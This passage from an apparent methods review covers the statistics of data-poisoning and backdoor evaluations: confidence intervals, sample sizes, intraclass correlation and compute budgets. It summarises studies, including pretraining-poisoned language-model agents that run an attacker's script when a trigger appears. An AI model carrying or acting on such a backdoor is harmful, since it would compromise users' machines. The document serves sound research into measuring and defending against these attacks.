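By 100 runs, the choice of confidence interval method hardly matters at success rates near 50%. With ten runs or fewer, the Wald interval can include rates below 0% or above 100%, or have zero width.

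Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call them "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson interval for samples of up to 40, or a Bayesian interval that gives very similar results. For larger samples, they suggest adding two successes and two failures to the data and then using the textbook formula. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Their Bayesian interval initially treats all true rates as equally likely. For 8 successes in 10 runs, it extends from 48% to 94%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

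The Wilson interval is less reliable at extremely low or high rates. Brown and colleagues show that, for large $n$, its coverage drops to about 84% when the true rate is near $0.18/n$, or about 0.2% with 100 runs. At that rate, there is a 16% chance of seeing at least one success, and a single success puts the lower end of the interval just above the true rate. The exact calculation is safer for attacks that almost never or almost always work.

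In 2020, Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million training images. They reported that poisoning 0.05% of the images succeeded 80% of the time against an 18-layer network trained from scratch. On ImageNet they usually tested ten cases and trained one victim per case, so 80% corresponds to 8 successes in 10. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 8 in 10 runs from 44% to 97%, so the true success rate could be slightly under half or almost 100%.

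Eight successes are still strong evidence that the attack can work on ImageNet. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a clean model would rarely give a randomly chosen wrong label by accident, and even two or three successes would have been hard to explain without the poison. We can learn much less from the result about how reliable the attack is. Geiping and colleagues encouraged later researchers to draw new cases, and more of them if possible.

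They also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained models on customers' data without revealing how. They uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet, designed to make models label a particular otter as a Labrador retriever, and had the service train five models. One model gave "Labrador retriever" as its top answer for the otter. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 success in 5 is 0.5% to 72%.

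All five AutoML runs used the same case, so this interval applies only to that poisoned dataset. The attacker's label was among the top five answers in all five runs, which gives an interval of 48% to 100%. To attribute this result to the poison, we would also need to know how often a clean model puts "Labrador retriever" among its top five answers for this otter.

### When every run fails

If an attack never succeeds in $n$ runs, its true success rate could still be well above zero. An attack with success rate $p$ fails in all $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest remaining rate satisfies

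$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This limit is one-sided because it bounds only how high the rate could be. The upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is a little higher because that interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so 0.025 replaces 0.05.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper limit (one-sided) | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
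| 1 | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 45.1% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

If an attack fails in all three of three runs, its true success rate could still plausibly be above 50%, so a defence that blocks every attack in a very small test may be much weaker than it looks. When all $n$ runs fail and $n$ is at least 30, the one-sided upper limit is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Researchers need 29 failures in a row to show that a success rate is below 10%, 59 to show that it is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

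The same calculation gives a lower bound when every run succeeds. If ten out of ten runs succeed, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 74%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues used a rule of thumb for these extreme results. When an attack had fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, they calculated the standard error as if the observed rate were 50%. An attack with no successes in 100 trials therefore appears in their results as 0.0 ± 5.00. This avoids a misleading standard error of zero, but the resulting range doesn't correspond to any fixed level of confidence. With 100 trials, its upper end is 5%, which is above the 95% limit of 3.0%. In their from-scratch tests on TinyImageNet, which had only 25 trials, the upper end is 10%, which is below the 95% limit of 11.3%.

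### Choosing a margin of error

Before starting an experiment, researchers can work out how many runs they need for a given margin of error $d$, the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to $d$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

At a true rate of 50%, a margin of ten points requires $3.8416\times0.25/0.01=96.04$ runs, which we round up to 97. A margin of five points requires 385, because halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

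| True success rate | Runs for ±10 points | Runs for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 20% or 80% | 62 | 246 |
| 10% or 90% | 35 | 139 |

The formula uses the same approximation as the Wald interval, which is good enough for planning at these sample sizes. At a 50% success rate, the Wilson interval needs 93 runs instead of 97 for the ten-point margin. Since nobody knows the true rate in advance, the safest plan is to assume 50%, which requires the most runs. A rough estimate from a pilot experiment can justify a smaller number, but an estimate from ten runs is very uncertain.

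Schwarzschild and colleagues chose 100 trials per experiment as a compromise between thoroughness and computation, since every trial requires training another model. At a true success rate of 50%, 100 trials give a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 9.8 percentage points. With ten trials, the margin would be about 31 points.

### Comparing two success rates

Researchers often care most about the difference between two success rates, such as those of a new attack and an old one. Each estimate has its own error, so measuring the difference to within a given margin takes more runs than measuring either rate alone.

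Suppose each attack gets $n$ runs on its own randomly drawn cases, and the observed rates are $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat p_1-\hat p_2)=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}$$

Two attacks can have significantly different success rates even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. Relying on overlap to compare them is therefore a mistake, and a common one. If one attack succeeds in 43 of 100 runs and another in 57, their Wilson intervals overlap by more than five points, but the difference is barely significant at the 5% level under a standard test.

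To choose $n$, we also need to decide how often the experiment should detect a real difference. This probability is the power of the experiment, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the two true rates. If the attacks were equally good, the difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}$, and a test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 times this value. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must lie above it by 0.84 standard errors, because a normal variable is greater than −0.84 with probability 80%. Solving for $n$ gives the number of runs for each attack:

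$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| True rates | Runs per attack for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 45% and 55% | 392 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 10% and 40% | 32 |
| 50% and 90% | 20 |

The total number of runs is twice the number shown. The same table applies to comparing an attack's success with and without a defence. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small samples, requires about 38 runs per attack instead of 32 to distinguish a 10% success rate from 40%, and 219 instead of 199 to distinguish 10% from 20%.

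With only ten runs per attack, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference between success rates of 10% and 40% 29% of the time. Finding no significant difference in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence that the attacks are equally effective. These calculations assume that researchers fix the number of runs in advance, since stopping as soon as a difference looks significant produces more false alarms.

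### 45% against 55% on the same 100 scenarios

Geiping and colleagues also ran gradient matching on the CIFAR-10 benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues had created. Against an 18-layer network, poisons crafted on one network succeeded in 45 of 100 trials, and the number rose to 55 when the poisons were crafted on four networks together.

If the two sets of trials were independent, the ten-point difference would have a standard error of 7.0 points and a 95% interval from −4 to 24. Two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. The Bayesian approach that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives about a 92% probability that the four-network version is better, if all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand. The evidence favours using four networks, but it isn't conclusive.

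The extra crafting networks barely changed success on two other architectures, which rose from 36% to 37% on one and fell from 8% to 7% on the other. All the crafting networks had the same 18-layer architecture, so the extra networks might help only against victims of that type, or the ten-point gain might be chance. By contrast, crafting on a mix of all three architectures raised success on the hardest one from 8% to 35%. That gap has a standard error of 5.5 points, so 100 trials are plenty to establish it.

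Success rates can also differ between papers because of chance or small differences in setup. For MobileNetV2, one of these architectures, Geiping and colleagues report 36% success with poisons crafted on a single network, while Schwarzschild and colleagues report 25% for gradient matching on their benchmark. If the trials were independent and the true rates equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time.

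However, the trials behind the 45% and 55% were not independent. The benchmark uses fixed random seeds to choose the targets and the images to poison, so every method is tested on the same 100 scenarios. Some scenarios are easy for both methods and others are hard for both. A paired analysis compares the two results within each scenario, which removes much of this shared variation.

Only the scenarios where one attack worked and the other failed help show which method is better. Let $b$ be the number of scenarios where only the one-network attack worked and $c$ the number where only the four-network attack worked. We know from the totals that $c-b=10$, but not how large $b$ and $c$ are. If the methods were equally good, each of these scenarios would be equally likely to favor either one. McNemar's test measures how surprising the observed split would be under that assumption.

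| Only one-network attack worked ($b$) | Only four-network attack worked ($c$) | Standard error of the difference | Two-sided p-value (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.0 points | 0.002 |
| 5 | 15 | 4.4 points | 0.04 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.4 points | 0.10 |
| 20 | 30 | 7.0 points | 0.20 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the methods were equally good. All four rows are consistent with the published 45% and 55%. If the methods disagreed on 20 scenarios or fewer, the difference would be significant at the 5% level. If they disagreed on about 50, as we would expect if their results were unrelated, pairing would not help.

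Pairing can't remove the randomness of training, so two equally good attacks will sometimes disagree on a scenario by chance. If the attacks have an average success rate of 50% and differences between scenarios account for 60% of the variance in outcomes, they will disagree on about 20 of 100 scenarios. Bowyer and colleagues caution that pairing makes an estimate less precise if the two sets of results are negatively correlated. That seems unlikely here, since a target that is easy for one version of gradient matching should usually be easy for the other. Publishing the outcome of every scenario would let readers do the paired analysis without training more models.

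### Backdoor success rates

For backdoors, where each run yields a percentage, the binomial formulas no longer apply to the runs, but we can estimate the uncertainty from how much the percentages vary. If $m$ runs have mean $\bar a$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% t-interval for the average success rate over all possible runs is

$$\bar a\pm t_{m-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

The multiplier $t_{m-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. It is larger than 1.96 because a standard deviation calculated from a few runs is itself uncertain.

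| Runs | Multiplier $t_{m-1}$ | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 × $s$ |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 × $s$ |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 × $s$ |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 × $s$ |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 × $s$ |

With three seeds, the margin is about two and a half times the standard deviation. Lelle's runs with 20 poisoned examples averaged 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 17.1 points, so the interval extends from 30% to 115%. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so we know only that the average is probably above 30%. If the standard deviation stayed the same, 14 runs would bring the margin below ten points.

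This is far fewer than the 97 runs needed for a yes-or-no outcome with a 50% success rate, where the standard deviation is 50 points. Comparing methods also takes fewer runs. If the percentages vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, about ten runs per method are enough to detect a 20-point difference with 80% power.

The t-interval works best when the success rates roughly follow a bell curve. It becomes unreliable when most runs are close to 0% or 100%, or when the backdoor works completely in some runs and not at all in others. For example, three runs with success rates of 100%, 100% and 0% give an interval from −77% to 210%.

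If all three runs reach 100%, as Lelle's did with 25 poisoned examples, the standard deviation is zero and the t-interval shrinks to a point, as the Wald interval does. We can still get a meaningful lower limit by counting each run as a success if it reached 100% on the test prompts. With three successes in three runs, we can be 95% confident that at least 37% of all such runs would succeed.

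## Should the runs go to more seeds or to more targets?

The run counts in the previous section apply when each victim run has its own newly drawn case. Some researchers instead train several victims on each case. Geiping and colleagues, for example, trained eight victims on each of ten CIFAR-10 cases. Those 80 runs measure the average success rate less precisely than 80 runs on 80 different cases would, because victims trained on the same poisoned dataset tend to give the same result.

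If an attack takes little compute to craft, the best way to measure its average success rate is usually to train one or two victims per case and test as many cases as possible. Training more victims per case makes sense when crafting takes far more compute than training, or when the question is about one particular poisoned dataset.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

In the earlier example, the attack always works on half of all targets and never on the rest. Every run on the same target then has the same result, so 80 runs, eight on each of ten targets, give only ten independent observations. If every target instead had the same chance of success, the 80 runs would give 80 independent observations, however they were divided among targets.

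The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, describes where an attack lies between these extremes. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between cases. The outcome of a random run on a random case has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, which splits into two parts:

$$\mu(1-\mu)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{between runs of one case}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

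$\rho$ is 1 for the all-or-nothing attack and 0 when every target is equally easy. It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two victims of the same case. If the average success rate is 50% and $\rho$ is 0.5, an attack that worked on the first victim has a 75% chance of working on the second.

Extra victims reduce only the variance between runs of one case. Averaging $m$ runs divides that part by $m$ and leaves the variance between cases unchanged. Averaging over $n$ cases then divides both parts by $n$:

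$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The last fraction is the variance that $nm$ independent runs would give. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective number of runs. With eight victims per case and $\rho=0.5$, the design effect is 4.5, so 80 runs are equivalent to about 18 independent runs.

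The gain from extra victims is also limited, because the effective number of runs approaches $n/\rho$ as $m$ grows. Ten cases with $\rho=0.5$ can therefore never be worth more than 20 independent runs, even with a thousand victims each.

The same problem affects other repeated tests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 language models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74. Confidence intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

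### Recalculating the errors in Witches' Brew

Geiping and colleagues calculated their standard errors from the ten case averages, so we can work out the design effect by dividing the reported standard error by the one that 80 independent runs would give and squaring the result.

One experiment with the Poison Frogs objective against a six-layer network had a success rate of 52.50%, with a standard error of 12.85 points. If its 80 runs had been independent, the standard error would have been 5.58 points. The design effect is therefore $(12.85/5.58)^2\approx5.3$, so the 80 runs gave about as much precision as 15 independent ones.

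| Experiment | Success rate ± reported standard error | Standard error for 80 independent runs | Design effect | Effective runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, eight crafting networks | 78.75% ± 11.77 | 4.57 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Gradient matching, six-layer victim | 86.25% ± 9.43 | 3.85 | 6.0 | 13 |
| Gradient matching, no augmentation in crafting | 32.50% ± 12.27 | 5.24 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Poison Frogs, six-layer victim | 52.50% ± 12.85 | 5.58 | 5.3 | 15 |
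| MetaPoison, six-layer victim | 35.00% ± 11.01 | 5.33 | 4.3 | 19 |
| Gradient matching, 50 crafting steps | 40.00% ± 10.87 | 5.48 | 3.9 | 20 |
| Gradient matching, 18-layer victim (first report) | 91.25% ± 6.14 | 3.16 | 3.8 | 21 |
| Bullseye Polytope, 18-layer victim | 3.75% ± 3.56 | 2.12 | 2.8 | 28 |
| MetaPoison, 18-layer victim | 42.50% ± 8.33 | 5.53 | 2.3 | 35 |
| Gradient matching, 18-layer victim (second report) | 90.00% ± 3.87 | 3.35 | 1.3 | 60 |
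| Poison Frogs, 18-layer victim | 1.25% ± 1.19 | 1.24 | 0.9 | 87 |

The design effects range from about 1 to 7. Three more experiments with the same design, not shown in the table, have values between 2.8 and 4.0. The attack in the bottom row succeeded only once, and clustering can't be detected from a single success, so its value of 0.9 is no evidence that runs on the same case are independent.

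Bullseye Polytope's average success rate of 3.75% doesn't show how much the results differed between targets. The rate means three successes in 80 runs. The standard error would be 1.81 points if those successes were on three different targets, and 2.53 if two were on one target and the third on another. The reported 3.56 is possible only if all three were on the same target. The attack therefore worked on three of eight victims for one target and never worked for the other nine, though the average alone might suggest a small risk to every target.

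The same arithmetic shows that Geiping and colleagues divided by ten, the number of cases, when they calculated the variance between cases. Dividing by nine, the usual correction for small samples, raises every design effect by 11%. The Poison Frogs result on the six-layer network then has a design effect of 5.9, so its 80 runs are worth about 14 independent ones. Its 95% t-interval is 22% to 83%, whereas treating the 80 runs as independent would give 42% to 63%.

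The design effect of 6.6 is less certain than the others because ten cases with eight yes-or-no outcomes each cannot produce a rate of 78.75% with a standard error of 11.77. The largest design effect that fits the stated design is 6.0.

Ten cases are also too few to measure a design effect precisely. The two gradient matching results on the 18-layer network, 91.25% and 90.00%, have the same reported settings, and their totals differ by one success. The published numbers for the first fit only one pattern, in which the attack succeeded on all eight victims in eight cases, on six in another and on three in the last. In the second, it succeeded on at least five victims in every case. The second result's failures were spread over a few more cases, which lowered the estimated design effect from 3.8 to 1.3.

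Across the 14 experiments with a non-zero standard error, the median design effect is 3.9, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.4. However, Geiping and colleagues used the same random seeds to compare methods, so these experiments share their targets and don't provide 14 independent estimates.

### An estimate from 900 attacks

Xu and colleagues ran 900 airplane attacks with eight trials each, which allows a better estimate. Of these attacks, 58.67% worked in all eight trials, 23.89% in four to seven, and 17.44% in three or fewer. To calculate $\rho$ from these shares, we also need to know how the results are distributed within the lower two groups.

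The simplest assumption is that every count within a group is equally common. This gives an average success rate of 78.4%, close to the reported 78.94%, so the assumption is at least plausible. The variance of the observed case rates is then about 59% of $\mu(1-\mu)$. Some of this variance is chance, because each rate comes from only eight trials. Solving $\rho+(1-\rho)/8=0.59$ removes the chance part and gives $\rho\approx0.53$.

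The published shares and average alone allow values from about 0.3 to 0.8, depending on how the results are distributed within the groups. A separate experiment supports the middle of this range. When Xu and colleagues targeted high-EPA airplanes with the label "bird", the success rate averaged 46.8% with a standard deviation of 37.2 points between targets, which gives 0.49 by the same calculation.

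Both estimates assume that the eight trials of a case are independent and share an underlying success rate. They also come from one class of images and one attack. The intraclass correlation can change with the strength of the attack and the group of targets. With 0.1% of the training set poisoned, the reported spreads for dogs imply a correlation of about 0.1 for high-EPA images and 0.6 for low-EPA ones, although both groups were small.

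A value of 0.5 is therefore reasonable for planning, but a pilot experiment with at least two victims per case can check it. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their programming problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Each half contained about 50 problems, far more than the ten cases in a typical *Witches' Brew* experiment.

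Medical researchers face a similar problem when they assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* describes how researchers can re-estimate the intraclass correlation during a trial and adjust the sample size. It warns that nobody knows how early the estimate becomes stable.

### The best number of victims per case

If new cases take no work to prepare, one victim per case always gives the most precise average for a fixed number of runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with 400 runs of an AI agent. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each. If the two variances were equal ($\rho=0.5$), the reduction would still be 65%.

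In poisoning research, each new case also requires crafting. Let $C$ be the cost of crafting one case and $T$ the cost of one victim run. An evaluation with $n$ cases and $m$ victims per case then costs $B=n(C+mT)$. Substituting $n=B/(C+mT)$ into the variance formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{B}\,(C+mT)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

When we multiply out the two brackets, only two terms depend on $m$. The term $\rho Tm$ grows with more victims per case, because they use money that could pay for new cases. The term $(1-\rho)C/m$ shrinks, because more victims make better use of each crafted dataset. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

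$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{C}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for programming problems, where $C$ is the cost of writing and checking a problem. The formula doesn't include the budget $B$, so researchers with more money should test more cases and leave the number of victims per case unchanged.

For gradient matching, crafting takes roughly as much compute as one victim run. Eight restarts of 250 steps on 500 images process a million images, which equals 20 epochs (full passes through CIFAR-10). Each step also requires a second differentiation, which about doubles the compute, so the total is close to the 40 epochs of a victim run. This rough estimate leaves out training the clean network used for crafting, which all the cases can share. With $C=T$ and $\rho=0.5$, the best choice is one victim per case.

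MetaPoison, the attack that Huang and colleagues developed, is far more expensive to craft. Geiping and colleagues count two unrolled training steps and one clean update for each of 60 crafting steps on each of 24 networks. They double the total to account for differentiating through the unrolled steps, which gives 8,640 epochs. Adding 253 epochs for pretraining the networks brings the cost to 8,893 epochs per case. (The pretraining sum should be 276, but the difference hardly matters.)

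Crafting poisons with MetaPoison takes 222 times as much compute as training one victim for 40 epochs, so the best number of victims per case at $\rho=0.5$ is $\sqrt{222}\approx15$. Huang and colleagues trained their victims for 200 epochs, which lowers the ratio to 44 and the best number to about seven. Their main experiment on training from scratch used six victims for each of ten targets, which is close to this optimum.

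| Crafting cost ÷ cost of a run | $\rho=0.25$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient matching, roughly) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 44 (MetaPoison, 200-epoch victims) | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| 222 (MetaPoison, 40-epoch victims) | 26 | 15 | 9 |

Researchers don't need to match these numbers exactly. For MetaPoison with 40-epoch victims and $\rho=0.5$, using eight victims per case instead of 15 takes only about 2% more compute for the same precision, but using one takes 76% more.

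For gradient matching, reaching the same precision takes about two and a half times as much computation with eight victims per case as with one. Under the rough estimate above, ten cases with eight victims each take 3,600 epochs, which would be enough for 45 cases with one victim each. At a true success rate of 50%, using the 45 cases would lower the standard error from 11.9 percentage points to 7.5.

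One run per case is often enough when most of the model is frozen. Xu and colleagues made only one attempt per case in their transfer learning experiments because the starting weights barely changed between runs. If repeated runs nearly always agree, $\rho$ in the formula is close to 1 and a second run adds almost nothing.

### The full bill

An evaluation of defences has to repeat these runs under many conditions. Its total cost is

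$$\text{cases}\times(\text{crafting}+\text{runs per case}\times\text{cost of a run})\times\text{defences}\times\text{attack variants}$$

The number of defences includes the undefended model, which provides the baseline. Different poisoning budgets, for example, count as attack variants. The formula assumes that the attacker crafts new poisons for every defence, as an adaptive attack requires. If the attacker ignores the defences, researchers can craft the poisons for each case once per attack variant and reuse them across defences.

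Suppose we want to test three defences and an undefended model at two poisoning budgets, which makes eight combinations. For each combination, we want the precision of 100 independent runs, which is a margin of error of about ten percentage points at a 50% success rate. The table below assumes that $\rho=0.5$, that each victim model trains for 40 epochs, and that we craft new poisons for every combination.

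| Attack | Victims per case | Cases per combination | Epochs per case | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 1 | 100 | 80 | 64,000 |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 57 | 360 | 164,160 |
| MetaPoison | 1 | 100 | 8,933 | 7,146,400 |
| MetaPoison | 15 | 54 | 9,493 | 4,100,976 |

Even the design that needs the least computation uses as much as 1,600 ordinary training runs. Reusing the poisons across defences would reduce that design's total to 40,000 epochs and the last row's to about 1.2 million. But the experiment would then test the defences only against an attacker who doesn't adapt to them. The totals exclude tuning the attacks and defences, and training any clean models for comparison.

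The time needed depends on the hardware and the network. Huang and colleagues needed about six GPU-hours to craft 500 MetaPoison images for CIFAR-10, or five if they loaded pretrained networks. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues estimated that crafting one MetaPoison dataset would take over 500 GPU-days on their hardware, while gradient matching took less than four GPU-hours. Crafting MetaPoison datasets for ten cases would therefore take one GPU more than 13 years, not counting victim training.

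Researchers can leave an attack out of an evaluation because it takes too long to craft. Xu and colleagues left out Convex Polytope, an attack on fine-tuned models, because one attempt took more than an hour on an NVIDIA 4090. Bullseye Polytope took about 100 seconds and Poison Frogs about 40. A large evaluation may therefore favour fast attacks, even though a real attacker with one target would have time for a slow one.

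For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues report times of up to 1 hour 40 minutes, but don't say whether this covers one run or all eight runs of an attack. Their 72,000 runs would take at most 15,000 GPU-hours if the time covers all eight runs, and at most 120,000 if it covers one.

### The bill for language models

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained language models on poisoned text and then turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's script whenever a trigger appeared. They trained three seeds for each combination of three model sizes, two kinds of trigger and two styles of poisoned document, or 36 models in all.

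Each of the 36 models trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 3.6 trillion in total. Using the common rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about $4.5\times10^{22}$ operations. Nearly two thirds of these were for the 12 largest models, which had 4 billion parameters each. Hu and colleagues trained the unpoisoned models and the models with lower poisoning rates once each.

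In a backdoor evaluation, the closest equivalent to a new target is a new trigger with its own set of poisoned documents. The choice of trigger had a large effect here. The more effective style of document stated the link between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose. With documents in this style, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. (A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.) Three seeds per trigger help confirm this gap, but they are little help in predicting how a third trigger would perform.

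Suppose researchers wanted to test ten triggers on the 4-billion-parameter model, using both styles of document, with two defences applied during pretraining and an undefended baseline. One run per combination would require training 60 models on 6 trillion tokens in total, using about $1.4\times10^{23}$ operations. That is roughly three times the pretraining computation for the original 36 models. With three seeds per combination, it would be more than nine times.

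The cost of crafting poisoned data is unlikely to justify running extra seeds for each trigger. Hu and colleagues used a commercial language model to write the poisoned text, which comes to about 100 million tokens per set at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Generating that text is probably much cheaper than pretraining a model on about 100 billion tokens. If so, a new trigger costs little more than a new seed, and the allocation formula favours one run per trigger for estimating average success across triggers.

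Even a few runs take a lot of computation when the model is large. Souly and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so each of their 13-billion-parameter models needed about 260 billion tokens. At that ratio, a larger model has both more parameters to train and more text to train on, so one run at 13 billion parameters takes about 470 times as much computation as one at 600 million.

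### When more seeds are the better choice

The design effect applies when researchers want to generalise to new cases. If they want to know how reliably one fixed poisoned dataset works, only repeated victim runs on that dataset help. Huang and colleagues, for example, trained 300 victims per set of poisons. The binomial formulas then apply directly, so a margin of error of ten points at a 50% success rate requires 97 victims trained on that dataset.

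The same applies to the average over a fixed group of cases. For the Poison Frogs result of 52.50%, the published numbers imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for the average over those ten poisoned datasets and about 13 points for the average over new targets. The binomial standard error of 5.6 points is too large for the first average and far too small for the second.

Researchers may also run out of suitable cases, for instance if they are studying a backdoor with a single known trigger. They can then make the result more precise only by repeating runs.

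Estimating the intraclass correlation requires at least two victims per case, which adds a modest amount of training. For gradient matching with $\rho=0.5$, reaching the precision of 100 independent runs takes 9,000 epochs with 75 cases and two victims each, compared with 8,000 epochs with 100 cases and one victim each.

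## How many runs do published evaluations use and report?

Most published evaluations use one to eight victim runs per case, and many use only one because each run requires training another model. The table below compares twelve papers, half of them from 2025 and 2026. Seven are evaluations discussed above, and three are older attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues reviewed. The last two are about backdoors. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) attacked models that generate both text and images. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested many attacks against many defences. The twelve papers are a convenience sample, so they can't show what share of all evaluations use repeated runs.

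| Paper | Year | Cases or settings | Repetition of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 2018 | 30 trials per experiment | 1 run |
| Convex Polytope | 2019 | 50 trials per experiment | 1 run |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 2019 | 10 trials on CIFAR-10 | 1 run |
| Geiping and colleagues | 2020 | 10 targets | 1 poison set, 8 runs (usually 1 run on ImageNet) |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 2021 | 100 targets (25 in one test) | 1 poison set, 1 run per architecture |
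| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | 12 attacks and 16 defences in up to 80 settings | No number in the evaluation settings |
| Souly and colleagues | 2025 | 24 configurations | 3 runs |
| Lelle | 2026 | 10 numbers of poisoned examples | 3 poison sets, 1 run each |
| Xu and colleagues | 2026 | 900 pairs of target and wrong label | 8 runs |
| Hu and colleagues | 2026 | 12 combinations of model size, trigger and document style | 3 runs |
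| *Phantom Transfer* | 2026 | 32 attacked and 96 defended combinations | 1 run |
| Braun and colleagues | 2026 | 36 combinations of attack, trigger and model | 1 run |

Papers that report a spread or an error don't all measure the same thing.

| Paper | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Standard error | Ten case averages |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Standard error | Single trials, each on a new target |
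| Souly and colleagues | Range, or a 95% interval in one experiment | Three seeds |
| Lelle | Standard deviation | Three seeds, each with new poisons |
| Xu and colleagues | Standard deviation | Differences between targets |
| *Phantom Transfer* | Variance | Combinations of model and topic, one run each |
| Braun and colleagues | None across training runs | |

A reader has to check whether the number after a "±" is a standard error or a standard deviation, because only the standard error shrinks as researchers add runs.

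### The 2021 benchmark

In an early systematic critique, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some poisoning experiments used a single model initialisation throughout or attacked only one target image. Poison Frogs had 30 trials per experiment and Convex Polytope had 50, but every experiment used the same pretrained models. The hidden trigger backdoor paper chose its class pairs at random, but showed only ten trials on CIFAR-10.

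To address this, they ran 100 trials per experiment, each time drawing one of ten trained copies of the network, a target image, a class to poison and the images to alter. Averaging over these trials accounts for chance variation in both the pretrained weights and the choice of target.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the older papers' fixed pairs of classes had distorted the results. Poison Frogs succeeded in 92% of trials with random pairs and 80% with the original pair, and Convex Polytope in 88% and 83%. The Poison Frogs gap is about 2.5 standard errors and probably real, but the Convex Polytope gap is only one standard error. They write that success rates change dramatically with random pairs, which overstates these differences. The original pair gave the lower rate for both attacks, so the fixed pairs had not made the attacks look stronger than they were.

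Changes to the training setup had much larger effects. When the victim model was trained with a standard optimiser and data augmentation, the success rate of Poison Frogs fell from 92% to 51% and that of Convex Polytope from 88% to 12%. The hidden trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 18% on a more modern network. With 100 trials per experiment, these drops are too large to be due to chance. An evaluation with many runs can still give misleading results if its training setup is unrealistic.

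The benchmark Schwarzschild and colleagues then published uses less variety in pretrained networks. In its transfer learning tests, which train only the last layer of a pretrained network, the attacker always receives the same pretrained network. The white-box tests, in which the attacker knows the victim's weights, use that network as the victim too. The 100 trials therefore cover many targets but only one set of pretrained weights. They kept the number of networks small so that researchers with modest computing resources could use the benchmark.

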